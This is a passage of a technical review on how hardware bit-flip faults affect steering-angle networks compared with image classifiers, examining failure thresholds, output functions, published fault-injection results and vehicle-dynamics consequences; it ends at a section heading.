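A fault either changes a classifier's label or leaves it the same, so silent corruption is easy to define. For a steering angle, Chen and colleagues write in the BinFI study that they know of "no clear definition". The strictest rule would count any change in the angle, but it would treat a change from 10 degrees to 10.001 as being as bad as a change from 10 to 90.

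They chose three thresholds, 5, 30 and 60 degrees, and counted deviations to the left and to the right. The TensorFI experiments used the same four thresholds as the range-restriction study, from 15 to 120 degrees. None of these numbers comes from a vehicle requirement. According to the BinFI study, whether a given corruption is a safety violation depends on the application.

Whether a deviation counts as a failure also depends on the angle it is measured from. BinFI defines silent corruption as a mismatch with the fault-free run, but describes the thresholds as deviations from the "correct" angle, which could also mean the human driver's. The fault-free and human angles are far apart for a model as inaccurate as Comma.ai's. Its fault-free error in the TensorFI tests has a root mean square of 24.12 degrees, about twice its average error, so it is badly wrong on some frames even without a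 fault. A 5-degree threshold measured from the human's angle would fail many of its normal outputs, and a fault could even count as an improvement. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem in BinFI by using only ten frames per model and checking that the network steered correctly on them without faults.

A researcher could avoid picking a threshold by plotting failure rate against tolerance and publishing the curve. The average deviation would be a poor substitute because a few very large errors would dominate it.

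Defining an error takes some judgement for classifiers too. Counting every wrong label equally treats mistaking one breed of dog for another as no less serious than reading a stop sign as permission to go. An error is easier to define for a classifier than for a steering network, but that doesn't make the error count a better measure of danger.

### Steering wheel or road wheels

The papers use only the term "steering angle", which could refer to the steering wheel or the front wheels. Five degrees is a small correction at the steering wheel, but at the front wheels it is a sharp turn at motorway speed. One very large angle among the papers' examples suggests that the term refers to the steering wheel, and the origin of the data is stronger evidence.

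Both steering models in the BinFI study ran on a set of dashcam images recorded around Rancho Palos Verdes and San Pedro, California. This matches the description in *driving datasets*, the page where Sully Chen (not the Chen who led the fault studies) published his recordings. That page lists a file name and an angle for each image, without specifying which angle it is.

The labels and thresholds are both steering-wheel angles. In his article for Towards Data Science, *How a High School Junior Made a Self-Driving Car*, Sully Chen explains that he read the angles from the car's internal data network, the CAN bus. To find out how the raw bytes corresponded to degrees, he turned the steering wheel to known positions, such as 90 and 135 degrees, and noted the bytes at each one.

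A typical car turns its front wheels by about one degree for every 15 degrees at the steering wheel. The next table shows the turn each threshold allows when the car should be driving straight ahead, assuming that ratio and 2.7 metres between the axles. Ignoring tyre slip, the turning radius is the distance between the axles divided by the tangent of the front-wheel angle.

| Steering-wheel error | Front-wheel error | Radius of the resulting curve |
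|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.33° | about 460 m |
| 15° | 1° | about 155 m |
| 30° | 2° | about 77 m |
| 60° | 4° | about 39 m |
| 120° | 8° | about 19 m |

Even the 15-degree threshold allows an error that would put a car on a straight motorway into a fairly tight bend if the error lasted. A 120-degree threshold allows almost a U-turn. In a car park the same errors might not matter much. No single threshold in degrees suits both situations, and the looser ones allow too much error for fast driving.

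### Linear outputs

The original Dave and most other regression networks end in a linear layer, whose output is just a weighted sum of the last activations. Zhao and colleagues point out that the final layers of openpilot's Supercombo network produce distances and speeds this way and "cannot mask" distortions from earlier layers.

A linear output layer passes errors through, but a classifier's logits come from a linear layer too. In a regression network, the ReLU and pooling layers before the output can still mask errors. The network lacks only the classifier's final step, which compares the logits to choose a label.

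### Dave's arctangent output

The Dave model in the fault experiments differs slightly from Nvidia's. *Ranger* (2020), an earlier version of the range-restriction study, cites Sully Chen's code as the source of the model. Nvidia's network ends in a plain weighted sum of ten values. Chen writes that he put an arctangent after this sum because he thought it would help the network recover an angle from the slopes in the image, but that in practice it "really didn't make a difference" to how well the network steered. A programmer who rebuilt the network for the blog post *Nvidia Autopilot Model* (2017) also found an arctangent in Chen's code, and replaced it with tanh, a similarly shaped function that came with the Keras software library.

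*Ranger* uses the arctangent to explain why Dave is so sensitive to faults. If this means that the function magnifies errors, it is wrong. For an input *u*, the slope of the arctangent is

1 / (1 + *u*²)

This is 1 when *u* is zero and smaller everywhere else, so the error in the output, in radians, is never larger than the error in the input. The next table compares this output with a linear output in radians. In both cases the correct input is 0.2, which gives an angle of about 11 degrees.

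| Error before the output | Angle error, linear | Angle error, arctangent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29° | 24° |
| 4 | 229° | 65° |
| 1,000 | 57,296° | 79° |

The arctangent gives the smaller error every time. But the table also suggests a more charitable reading of *Ranger*, because partly reducing an internal error helps less when the output uses an arctangent. If a protection shrinks the internal error from 1,000 to 4, the linear output improves greatly, while the arctangent output's error only falls from 79 degrees to 65.

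Using radians probably also makes steering networks more sensitive. Fifteen degrees is only 0.26 radians, so if a linear network works in radians and a flip in the BinFI format hits its final sum, any bit worth 0.5 or more breaks a 15-degree tolerance. In a network that works in degrees, the harmful bits start at 16, so five more bits are safe. Switching to degrees helps against faults in earlier layers only if the activations there are larger too. If retraining just makes the final weights 57 times larger, they magnify errors from earlier layers by the same factor, which cancels the benefit. *Ranger* includes a Dave model retrained in degrees, which gives some evidence on whether the switch helps.

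The output range raises another doubt about the explanation. Sully Chen used TensorFlow, whose documentation gives the arctangent's range as −π/2 to π/2, or −90 to 90 degrees. *Ranger* gives an example in which a fault changes a correct steering angle of 156.58 degrees to −46.47, but a plain arctangent cannot produce 156.58. The paper also reports that about 4% of faults in the original Dave moved the angle by more than 120 degrees. With a plain arctangent, this could happen only on frames where the correct angle was more than 30 degrees from straight and the fault moved it to the other side.

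The most natural explanation is that the code multiplies the arctangent by a constant. A factor of two would extend the range to 180 degrees in either direction, which covers the example, and raise the steepest slope to 2. Errors near the centre could then at most double, which is far too little to explain large failures by itself.

### Bounded outputs look plausible

An arctangent or tanh output limits how large a steering error can be, but it can also make a fault harder to detect. A linear output has no such limit, so a large fault can produce a command to turn the steering wheel by 57,000 degrees, which even the simplest check would reject. An arctangent output turns the same fault into a command of about 90 degrees, which the check could accept because drivers routinely turn the wheel that far at junctions.

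The arctangent also turns a floating-point infinity, an obvious sign of a fault, into an ordinary angle of exactly 90 degrees. The arctangent of a NaN is still a NaN, which remains easy to detect.

A steering output of 57,000 degrees is always wrong. An output stuck at its limit is still suspicious, especially at high speed, but recognising the error takes some knowledge of what the car is doing.

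### Angles in bins

A designer can give a steering network something like a classifier's margin by dividing the angles into bins and treating each bin as a label. Sully Chen's first attempt did this with an AlexNet classifier and 10-degree bins.

If the network outputs the middle of the highest-scoring bin, small errors in the scores have no effect on the angle. However, this rounding adds an error of up to 5 degrees even without faults. A larger fault can give any bin the highest score, including one far from the correct bin. A move to the next bin changes the angle by only about 10 degrees, so counting every change of bin as a failure would be stricter than a 15-degree tolerance.

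Chen didn't report the winning bin. He blended the scores into one angle, reasoning that if 20 and 30 degrees are equally likely, the true angle is probably about 25. Blending gives a smoother command but gives up the margin. Suppose a fault shifts a fifth of the total score to a bin at 100 degrees and leaves two fifths each at 20 and 30. The highest scores are still at 20 and 30, but the blended angle is now

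0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 40

and the car steers 15 degrees too far. A network that looks like a classifier on the inside can thus be as exposed as any other regression network. What counts is how the software reads the scores.

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, by Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, treats steering-angle prediction both as classification and as regression, but it tests deliberately altered camera images rather than hardware faults. The same pairing would suit a hardware-fault experiment well. If both networks used the same images and the same earlier layers, any difference in failure rate would come from the output. Comparing Dave with a traffic-sign classifier, by contrast, changes the images, the layers and the task at once.

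### Several outputs at once

Supercombo has several groups of outputs, or heads, which share the same earlier layers. A fault inside one head affects only that head's outputs, while a fault in the shared layers can shift the predicted lane lines, lead car and path together, so they are all wrong but still consistent.

Silent corruption is also harder to define when a network has thousands of outputs. If any single number outside its tolerance counts as a failure, the failure rate rises with the number of outputs, even if most of them hardly matter for steering. If only the average counts, one badly wrong number can go undetected among the correct ones.

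Zhao and colleagues reduce the outputs to two quantities, the forward and sideways changes in the predicted path. To find faults that steer the car left, they look for the bits that most increase the sideways change, and for faults that steer it right they reverse the sign. For unintended acceleration they use the forward change, and for combined faults they add the two. They need no tolerance because they rank the bits by size of effect and judge the harm by lane departures and collisions in a simulator. This method works for finding the worst faults but can't measure what share of all faults is harmful.

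### Faults in the last layer

A classifier has no protection against a fault that strikes after it compares the labels' scores. In the TensorFI study, Chen and colleagues injected bit flips into each type of operation in a small image classifier. Flips in ArgMax, which picks the label with the highest score, produced a wrong answer almost 100% of the time.

This is expected, because ArgMax outputs a label number, and every bit of a label number matters. If 2 stands for "truck" and 3 for "car", flipping the lowest bit swaps one for the other. Flipping the lowest bit of a steering angle moves the wheel by only a tiny fraction of a degree, so the steering network is more robust than the classifier at the last step. Flips in the higher bits of a label number often give a label that doesn't exist, which the software can detect.

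In the layer just before the output function, the steering network is again more vulnerable than the classifier. A classifier can still pick the right label when a logit is damaged, but an error in Dave's final sum goes directly into the arctangent and changes the steering angle. The range-restriction experiments left out the last layer, so their rates don't include faults where a steering network has the least protection. Including them would change an average over random weight faults only slightly, because Dave's last layer has ten weights and one constant out of about 250,000 parameters.

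## What fault-injection experiments found

Three studies have injected the same kinds of hardware fault into both steering networks and image classifiers: the BinFI, TensorFI and range-restriction studies. In all three, a single fault was more likely to cause silent data corruption (SDC) in the steering networks, at least on average. The gap varies widely. In the BinFI tests, the steering network Dave had almost six times the share of critical bits that the classifier VGG16 had, while in the range-restriction tests the steering networks' average SDC rate was only one and a half times that of the classifiers.

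### Critical bits in the BinFI study

In the BinFI study, Chen and colleagues compared two steering networks, Dave and the Comma.ai model, with two classifiers. VGG11 recognised German traffic signs, and VGG16 recognised vehicles in ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. The researchers flipped every bit of selected values in each network, one at a time, so the results are exact counts for those values. For the classifiers, any change of label counted as silent corruption.

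| Network | Failure criterion | Bits tested | Critical bits | Critical bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | more than 5° | 4,289,160 | 52.9% | 16.4 |
| Dave | more than 30° | 4,289,160 | 48.8% | 15.1 |
| Dave | more than 60° | 4,289,160 | 40.9% | 12.7 |
| Comma.ai | more than 5° | 8,144,320 | 41.2% | 12.8 |
| Comma.ai | more than 30° | 8,144,320 | 32.9% | 10.2 |
| Comma.ai | more than 60° | 8,144,320 | 27.2% | 8.4 |
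| VGG11 | wrong label | 4,483,840 | 18.0% | 5.6 |
| VGG16 | wrong label | 186,000 | 9.1% | 2.8 |

The last column is an average over the 31 non-sign bits in each value. For Comma.ai at 5 degrees, the paper prints 41.71%, but its counts (3,352,848 critical bits out of 8,144,320) give 41.17%, so the printed figure probably has two digits swapped.

Of the bits that were critical at a 5-degree tolerance, 77% in Dave and 66% in Comma.ai also moved the angle by more than 60 degrees, so counting small deviations as failures doesn't explain the gap. Even at a 60-degree tolerance, Comma.ai's share of critical bits was 1.5 times VGG11's and three times VGG16's.

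In the worked example with made-up weights, the classifier lost its advantage once the tolerance reached 30 degrees, but VGG11 still had a clear advantage over Comma.ai at 60 degrees. Comma.ai's share fell by about 4 percentage points each time the tolerance doubled. At that rate, the tolerance would have to reach roughly 300 degrees, most of a full turn of the steering wheel, for Comma.ai to match VGG11.

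The table of critical bits covers only two of the six classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested. It omits the four smaller ones, including AlexNet and LeNet, and LeNet did much worse than average in a later experiment.

### SDC rates in the TensorFI study

The TensorFI study compared the Comma.ai steering model with ten classifiers, using 1,000 random injections on each of ten inputs. With one bit flip per run, Comma.ai had the highest rate of silent data corruption (SDC), and a recurrent network had the lowest, at under 1%. The study shows the other rates in a bar chart, without exact figures.

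The ranking of the networks changes with the injection method. *Fault Injection for TensorFlow Applications* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the extended journal version, lists the best and worst network for each method.

| Injection method | Most resilient | Least resilient |
|---|---|---|
| One bit flip per run | Recurrent network | Comma.ai |
| A bit flip in each type of operation | AlexNet | ResNet |
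| Bit flips at a set rate per operation | Simple neural network | ResNet |
| Random values at a set rate per operation | SqueezeNet | Comma.ai |

ResNet, a deep image classifier, came last in the two middle rows, but the methods in those rows inject more faults into networks with more operations or more types of operation, so they don't compare the networks under the same number of faults.

The bottom row, which is more informative, shows what happened when the tool replaced values with random numbers. This usually disturbs a network less than flipping a high bit. SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, kept a low SDC rate however many values the tool replaced. Comma.ai did worst, even though ResNet has more operations and so received more faults. This matches the margin argument's prediction for moderate errors, but random replacement is a less realistic model of a hardware fault than a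 bit flip.

### Unprotected rates in the range-restriction study

In the range-restriction study, Chen and colleagues first measured how often faults corrupted the output of the unprotected networks. The average SDC rate was 14.92% for six classifiers, 24.98% for Comma.ai and 20.42% for Dave. The steering rates are averages over tolerances of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees, so they would be higher at 15 degrees alone. For the three classifiers that used ImageNet, the researchers measured both changes in the top label and cases where the correct label dropped out of the top five. They don't specify whether the 14.92% average includes the looser top-five measure.

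The image classifier LeNet had a silent data corruption (SDC) rate of about 20%, practically the same as that of the steering network Dave. Choosing the class with the highest score therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will have a lower SDC rate than a steering network.

The paper's conclusion gives 23.76% for the steering networks. This is the average of Comma.ai's 24.98% and the 22.54% that Chen and colleagues report for a Dave model retrained to output degrees, not the average of the two rates above. Switching to degrees didn't make Dave less sensitive to faults. Without protection, the retrained model failed slightly more often than the original (22.54% against 20.42%), even though it steered more accurately. Larger final weights may have cancelled the benefit of using degrees.

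Chen and colleagues also flipped two to five bits at once, each in a different value, in LeNet, ResNet and the two steering networks. The average SDC rate was 47.55% for the classifiers and 58.38% for the steering networks. Most of this increase follows from the number of flips. If one flip causes corruption with probability *p*, and the flips act independently, then *k* flips cause it with probability

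1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The steering networks' average error rate for a single flip is 22.7%. If each flip independently had that chance of causing an error, the rate would be 40% for two flips, 54% for three, 64% for four and 72% for five. These average 58%, almost exactly the measured rate, so the multiple-flip test adds little new evidence about output types. The ratio between the steering networks' and classifiers' rates is smaller than for single flips, partly because both rates are closer to 100% and partly because LeNet is one of only two classifiers in the test.

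Another test used 16-bit fixed-point numbers, with 14 bits for the whole-number part and 2 for the fraction. The average SDC rate over all eight networks was 15.11%, compared with about 16.9% in the 32-bit format. The text gives no separate averages for steering networks and classifiers.

### Tolerances and normal errors

The 5-degree tolerance in the BinFI study is hard to justify for Comma.ai, whose average error without any fault is 12.6 degrees. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 24.1 degrees. A 5-degree shift that is unrelated to the normal error would raise this to only

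√(24.1² + 5²) = 24.6

Over a long drive, such a fault would hardly change the model's accuracy. The same shift would matter more for Dave, raising its root-mean-square error from 9.8 to 11.0.

It might be fairer to base the tolerance on each network's normal error. A tolerance of 2.5 times the root-mean-square error would be about 60 degrees for Comma.ai and 25 degrees for Dave. At 60 degrees, 27% of Comma.ai's bits were critical. At 30 degrees, the closest tolerance to 25 that BinFI tested, 49% of Dave's were. Both shares are still above VGG11's 18%, but Dave now looks much worse than Comma.ai, and the gap between the two steering networks is larger than the one between Comma.ai and VGG11.

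The classifiers' failure criterion is also crude, because a wrong label may have no effect on driving. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (2022), tested 30 classifiers and separated dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. If a car mistakes a bus for a cab, it will still brake, but it may not brake for an albatross. Without faults, about 5% of the classifiers' mistakes were safety-critical. Among mistakes that hardware faults caused, the share was as high as 40%. (Their abstract describes the increase as up to four times, while these two figures imply eight.)

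When a fault changes a label, the new label is often far from the right one, as expected if a huge internal error determines the label almost regardless of the image. But at least 60% of the fault-caused mistakes that Laskar and colleagues studied were harmless. If the same held for the classifiers in the range-restriction study, their rate of dangerous errors would be about 6% or less instead of 14.92%. A steering error of more than 60 degrees is rarely harmless at speed, so counting only dangerous errors would probably widen the gap between the two kinds of network. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different networks and the 6% depends on which mistakes Laskar and colleagues classed as dangerous.

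### Which operations the faults hit

In BinFI, Chen and colleagues injected faults into only one operation of each type, such as one convolution and one ReLU, except in the smallest networks. They acknowledge that the resilience of the same operation can vary by layer. In a small image classifier, Narayanan and colleagues measured an average SDC rate of 31% for faults in the first convolutional layer, 23% in the second, 14% in the fully connected layer and 5% in the output layer. The rate thus varied by a factor of six between layers of one network, as much as the largest gap between a steering network and a classifier in BinFI.

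If Dave kept the layer sizes of Nvidia's design, the BinFI study's tests must have left out the first two convolutional layers. The study's 4,289,160 bits, at 31 bits per value across ten images, come to 13,836 values per image. In Nvidia's design, the first convolutional layer outputs 72,912 values and the second 23,688, and BinFI tested all the values in each operation it covered.

This may explain why the two studies disagree about Dave. In the BinFI results, 48.8% of faults moved Dave's steering angle by more than 30 degrees, and 40.9% moved it by more than 60. The rate for 15 degrees must be at least as high as the rate for 30, so the average failure rate over thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees is at least about 35%, even if no fault moved the angle by more than 120. The range-restriction study, which spread its faults over every operation outside the last layer, measured an average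 of 20.42%. This difference of 14 percentage points is larger than the 8-point gap between the steering networks and the classifiers in the range-restriction study. For Comma.ai, the same calculation gives a minimum of 23%, which is compatible with the measured 24.98%.

The VGG16 result is even less representative. Some of the network's operations output more than three million values, so Chen and colleagues tested only the first 100 values of each chosen operation. An early layer of VGG16 produces 64 numbers for each of 224 × 224 positions in the image. TensorFlow, the software they used, normally stores all 64 numbers for one position before those for the next. If BinFI followed this order, the first 100 values came from two neighbouring positions in a corner of the image. A fault there affects fewer sums in the next layer than a fault in the middle, and it is usually far from the vehicle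 the network has to recognise. The 9.1% for VGG16 may therefore be too low, which would make the sixfold gap between VGG16 and Dave too large. VGG11 is a better comparison because BinFI tested every value in the VGG11 operations it covered.

### Ten images per network

All three studies used only ten inputs per network. In BinFI and the range-restriction study, Chen and colleagues chose inputs that the network handled correctly without faults. This makes it easy to attribute an error to the fault, but it may leave out the hardest images, where a classifier's margin is small, and it probably makes classifiers look more robust than they are. The effect on a steering network is harder to predict, because a steering angle has no margin even on frames the network steers correctly.

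Thousands of injections can't make up for having so few images. Suppose a researcher tests *n* images with *m* injections each, the average SDC rate is *p*, and the true rates of individual images have a standard deviation of *σ*. The standard error of the measured average is then roughly

√(*σ*²/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*nm*))

With ten images, 1,000 injections per image and a silent data corruption (SDC) rate of 20%, random variation between injections alone gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the SDC rate varies between images with a standard deviation of 5 points, that variation gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which more injections per image don't reduce. The TensorFI study reports error bars of up to 2.45 points but doesn't explain whether they account for differences between images.

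An experiment with traffic signs suggests that such differences can be too large for a test on ten images to represent. Narayanan and colleagues took 30 correctly recognised images of each of 43 types of sign and injected up to 100 bit flips into the first convolutional layer's output. With ten flips, the network still recognised about 25 of the 30 images for almost every type. With 100 flips, it recognised 29% of the images of the most resilient type, the priority-road sign, but only 9% for the least resilient. Signs with a distinctive shape and many training examples tended to be the most resilient.

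### Task, size and shared methods

The networks also differ in the difficulty of their tasks. Seven of the ten classifiers in the TensorFI study classify handwritten digits, which is much easier than steering. AlexNet had one of the lowest SDC rates on digits but one of the highest in later experiments by Narayanan and colleagues, where it classified objects in small colour photographs. They attribute the change to the harder images, although they had also switched to a new version of the injection tool. If difficulty raises the SDC rate this much, part of Comma.ai's poor result may come from the difficulty of driving scenes rather than from its continuous output.

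The networks also differ in size. Narayanan and colleagues found that widening the layers of a simple digit classifier from 16 to 512 units lowered the SDC rate with little change in accuracy, apparently because the extra units were redundant. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites an earlier comparison that also found larger, deeper networks more robust. Dave needs about 57 million arithmetic operations per image, while VGG16 needs about 310 billion, more than 5,000 times as many. VGG11 needs 87 million, which is much closer to Dave, so it gives a more reliable comparison. Dave's share of critical bits was 2.3 to 2.9 times VGG11's, depending on the tolerance.

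Size doesn't fully explain the difference between steering networks and classifiers. Comma.ai needs 18 million operations, more than the range-restriction study's version of AlexNet (11 million) but fewer than LeNet (25 million). The study reports the individual classifiers' rates only in a chart, so a comparison at equal size would need the underlying data.

The three studies aren't independent. Zitao Chen is the first author of all three, with Guanpeng Li and Karthik Pattabiraman as co-authors, and all the experiments ran on TensorFI or a modified version of it. The studies also share the Comma.ai model and several classifiers. A flaw in the tool, the images or the steering models could therefore affect all three results. Laskar and colleagues provide only partly independent evidence, since Li is also a co-author of their study and they extended the same tool.

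The models are also old. The two steering networks, Dave and the Comma.ai model, date from 2016, and the image classifiers LeNet, AlexNet and VGG are older. Neither steering network resembles the models in current driver-assistance software, which are far larger and output a planned path.

The three studies injected faults only into the results of operations, where the faults disappear after one frame. They did not test faults in weights, which persist across frames. Narayanan and colleagues later tested weight faults, but only in classifiers, and found that they caused silent corruption less often than faults in the layers' outputs. It remains unclear whether persistent faults are also more harmful in a steering network than in a classifier.

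### Evidence from object detectors

An object detector draws a labeled box around each object it finds, so it combines continuous outputs with classification. In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), Qutub, Geissler and colleagues flipped single bits in three FP32 detectors running on everyday photographs and driving scenes. The worst flips produced more than 100 false objects in one image or erased about 90% of the correct detections.

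Their failure criterion doesn't separate boxes from labels. A detection counts as correct only if it has the right label and its box overlaps the true one well enough. They measure overlap by dividing the area that both boxes cover by the total area they cover together, and they require at least 0.5. If a box has the right size but is shifted sideways by a distance *d*, and its width is *w*, the overlap is

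(*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*)

If a predicted box is the same size as the correct one but shifted sideways by a third of its width, their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.5. A box 90 pixels wide can therefore be 30 pixels out of place and still pass a test that requires an IoU of at least 0.5, so many faults could shift the boxes without counting as failures.

Qutub and colleagues note that their method can also ignore the labels. Running the same faults with and without the label check would show how many failures come from labels alone. It would not isolate the continuous outputs, because a detector also scores how likely each box is to contain an object, and a fault in that score can create or remove a box. Qutub and colleagues also say that results from different fault studies are hard to compare because researchers define silent corruption differently.

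*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) tested three object detectors and two image classifiers in the same set-up, using FP32 and single bit flips in weights and activations. Silent data corruption (SDC) rates were typically about 1–3%. These results show no sign of a large gap between networks with and without continuous outputs, but they don't rule one out, because the top of that range is three times the bottom. The failure criteria also differed between the two kinds of network, with a detector counted as failing whenever a fault made it add a false object or miss a real one.

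These rates are around ten times lower than those in the range-restriction study. The most likely reason is the number format, because far fewer bits can cause a drastic change in FP32 than in the 32-bit fixed-point format. The absolute rates for Dave and Comma.ai are therefore of little use for estimating the rates of a steering network that runs in FP32 or with 8-bit integers.

### Evidence from drones and openpilot

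Experiments with a drone suggest that faults in later layers do more harm when a network controls motion than when it classifies images. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) measured how far a drone flew safely after bit flips in its navigation network. Later layers were generally more vulnerable, and the most vulnerable was the last fully connected layer, which determines the drone's actions. In the small image classifier that Narayanan and colleagues tested, by contrast, the output layer was the least vulnerable. A classifier's final comparison of scores may mask late errors, which would explain the difference. But the two experiments used different networks, faults and measures of failure, so they can't confirm this explanation.

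In the most recent test of a driving network, random faults had little effect. Zhao and colleagues flipped random pairs of bits in the weights of openpilot's Supercombo network during 400 simulated drives. The car left its lane in 1% of the drives, the same rate as without faults, and followed another vehicle too closely in 0.5%, which never happened without faults. At first sight, this contradicts the claim that networks with continuous outputs are fragile.

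However, these random tests flipped only sign bits, where flips do much less harm than in high exponent bits. The tests also measured the car's motion rather than the network's output, so the driving software may have masked some of the errors. Zhao and colleagues did not test a classifier for comparison.

### A matched experiment

No published study appears to have applied the same hardware faults to the same layers and compared the effect on a continuous output with the effect on a label. The closest substitute is to count faults in a single classifier in two ways. In the AlexNet tests by Li and colleagues, about 15.6% of faults still affected the numbers at the end of the network, but only about 0.9% changed the label. A regression network with similar layers would fail about 18 times as often as the classifier if any change in its output counted as a failure. Any realistic tolerance would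 reduce this ratio by an amount that depends on the size of the remaining errors.

DroNet, a network for flying drones through city streets, would be a good starting point for a proper test. *Autonomous Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2021) describes it as an eight-layer residual network that takes a grey-scale image and outputs a steering angle and a collision probability. The two outputs share most of their layers, but each has its own final fully connected layer. The second output works like a classifier with two labels, "stop" and "go", if the drone stops whenever the probability exceeds a fixed limit. If the drone instead slows down gradually as the probability rises, both outputs are continuous and there is no classifier to compare with the steering output.

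A researcher would flip one bit in the layers shared by the steering and classification branches, run both branches, and record whether the angle leaves its tolerance and whether the label changes. Suppose that out of 1,000 flips, 150 spoil both outputs, 90 spoil only the angle and 20 spoil only the label. The silent data corruption (SDC) rate is then 24% for the angle and 17% for the label. The 150 shared failures add equally to both rates, so the gap of 7 percentage points comes from the flips that spoil only one output. Both branches receive the same fault, so differences in layers, number format and image can't cause the gap.

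The two DroNet branches still have different tasks, and one may depend more on the activations that the faults hit. A better design would have both branches predict the steering angle, one as a continuous number and the other as the highest-scoring of several 10-degree bins. The researcher could then convert that bin to degrees and apply the same tolerance to both predictions. Training the shared layers first and then freezing them would prevent either branch's training from adapting them to that branch. The experiment should also include several trained copies, since two training runs of the same design can produce networks with different weak points.

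The images should come from many drives and include sharp bends, junctions and frames that the network handles badly. The researcher could plot failure rate against tolerance and mark the point where the continuous branch does as well as the bins. The experiment would need separate runs for weights and activations, and for fixed-point numbers, FP32 and 8-bit integers.

The experiment would take a modest amount of computing time. With 500 images and 1,000 flips per image, it needs 500,000 runs for each trained copy and number format. The networks in the range-restriction study took an average of 9.4 milliseconds per image on graphics processors, and at that speed each set of runs would take 1.3 hours. The newer version of TensorFI makes a network run about 35 times slower, which would raise the time to about two days.

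## When a wrong output becomes dangerous motion

The failure rates so far count wrong outputs on single frames. In a moving car, the danger also depends on how long the wrong output lasts and how the rest of the control system responds.

### A two-degree error at 25 metres per second

A simple model of a car has a position (*x*, *y*), a speed *v*, a heading *θ*, a front-wheel angle *φ* and a distance *L* between the axles. The version that Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* is

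d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos *θ*

d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin *θ*

d*θ*/d*t* = *v* tan *φ* / *L*

The wheel angle sets how fast the heading changes, and the heading sets how fast the car moves sideways. The sideways shift from a constant steering error therefore grows with the square of time. For a car that starts out straight and has turned only a little,

*y* ≈ *v*² *t*² tan *φ* / (2*L*)

The table assumes a speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h), 2.7 metres between the axles and an error of 2 degrees at the front wheels, or about 30 degrees at the steering wheel.

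| Duration of the error | Sideways shift by then | Heading error | Sideways drift afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one frame) | 1 cm | 0.9° | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 16 cm | 3.7° | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 m | 9.3° | 4.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 4.0 m | 18.5° | 7.9 m/s |

Jha and colleagues count a car as out of its lane once it is 0.80 metres from the centre. In this example, the car reaches that distance in 0.45 seconds, or nine frames.

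The last column shows what happens if the wheels straighten again but nothing corrects the heading. One bad frame moves the car only 1 cm but leaves it pointing almost a degree off course, so it drifts another 40 cm in the next second.

A small error that lasts can therefore do more harm than a large, brief one. An error of 5 degrees at the steering wheel, which is within the strictest BinFI tolerance, moves the car 0.67 metres if it lasts a second. An error of 60 degrees for one frame moves it 2 cm and turns it by less than 2 degrees. At the lower speed of 10 m/s, the 2-degree error in the table shifts the car by 0.65 metres in a second instead of 4 metres.

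### Tyres and steering motors

The model assumes that the tyres never slip. The turn in the example needs a sideways acceleration of 8.1 m/s², over 80% of gravity. This is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road and beyond it on a wet one. A real car would probably turn less sharply than the model predicts, but it might skid. Jha and colleagues also leave out slopes, banked roads and weather.

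The model also lets the wheels jump to a new angle instantly. If the steering motor can turn the steering wheel by at most 200 degrees per second, a one-frame fault turns it 10 degrees instead of 30, and it takes another frame to return. The heading error is then 0.3 degrees instead of 0.9. A one-second fault gives the motor enough time to reach the full 30 degrees, and the car still moves 3.5 metres sideways.

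### Smoothing and feedback

Many control systems smooth their commands, for example by adding 80% of the previous command to 20% of the network's new output. If that output is wrong by 30 degrees for one frame, the command is wrong by 6 degrees in that frame, 4.8 in the next and 3.8 in the one after, and the error keeps shrinking from there.

| Between network and wheels | Heading error from a one-frame fault | Sideways shift during a one-second fault |
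|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9° | 4.0 m |
| Limit of 200° per second | 0.3° | 3.5 m |
| 80/20 smoothing | 0.9° | 2.8 m |

Smoothing lowers the peak steering error, but the small errors that remain add up to the original 30 degrees. Without any correction, the car ends up with the same heading error as it would without smoothing. Smoothing also prolongs the effect of a longer fault, with about a tenth of the steering error remaining ten frames after the network recovers.

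Smoothing helps mainly because it leaves time for feedback to correct the steering. After a transient fault, the next camera frame shows the car slightly off course, and the network steers it back as long as the fault is gone.

A corrupted weight also affects the steering correction. If it adds a constant error to the steering angle, but the network still steers back by 10 degrees for every metre the car is off centre, the car drifts until the error and the correction cancel out. With an error of 5 degrees it settles half a metre off centre, and with an error of 30 degrees it would need to be 3 metres off, which is outside its lane. If the fault instead fixes the output at a single value, the network no longer responds to the road, and the car drives in a circle.

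### When a brief fault outlasts its frame

The effect of a transient fault can last longer than one frame if the software stores the result. Openpilot's Supercombo network, for example, has a recurrent state, a set of numbers that it outputs on one frame and takes as input on the next. An error in these numbers can carry over even though the weights are correct. Jha, Cui and colleagues note in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* that corrupted internal state can keep producing wrong commands until the software restarts.

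A restart also ends most persistent corruption because it reloads the weights, but it does not fix a permanent hardware defect. In the same study, the researchers simulated a permanent defect by corrupting every result of one type of processor instruction, and a transient fault by corrupting a single result. The error from a permanent defect can come and go from frame to frame. If the planner and controller run on the same chip, the defect can also affect the software that would otherwise correct the network's errors.

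Permanent faults can produce errors consistent enough to look real. Qutub and colleagues found that, in a sequence of driving images, stuck bits made object detectors report nonexistent objects covering up to about 83% of the image. Software that tracks objects over several frames normally discards a false detection that appears only once, but it could accept one that recurs in later frames.

### Single-frame faults in DriveFI

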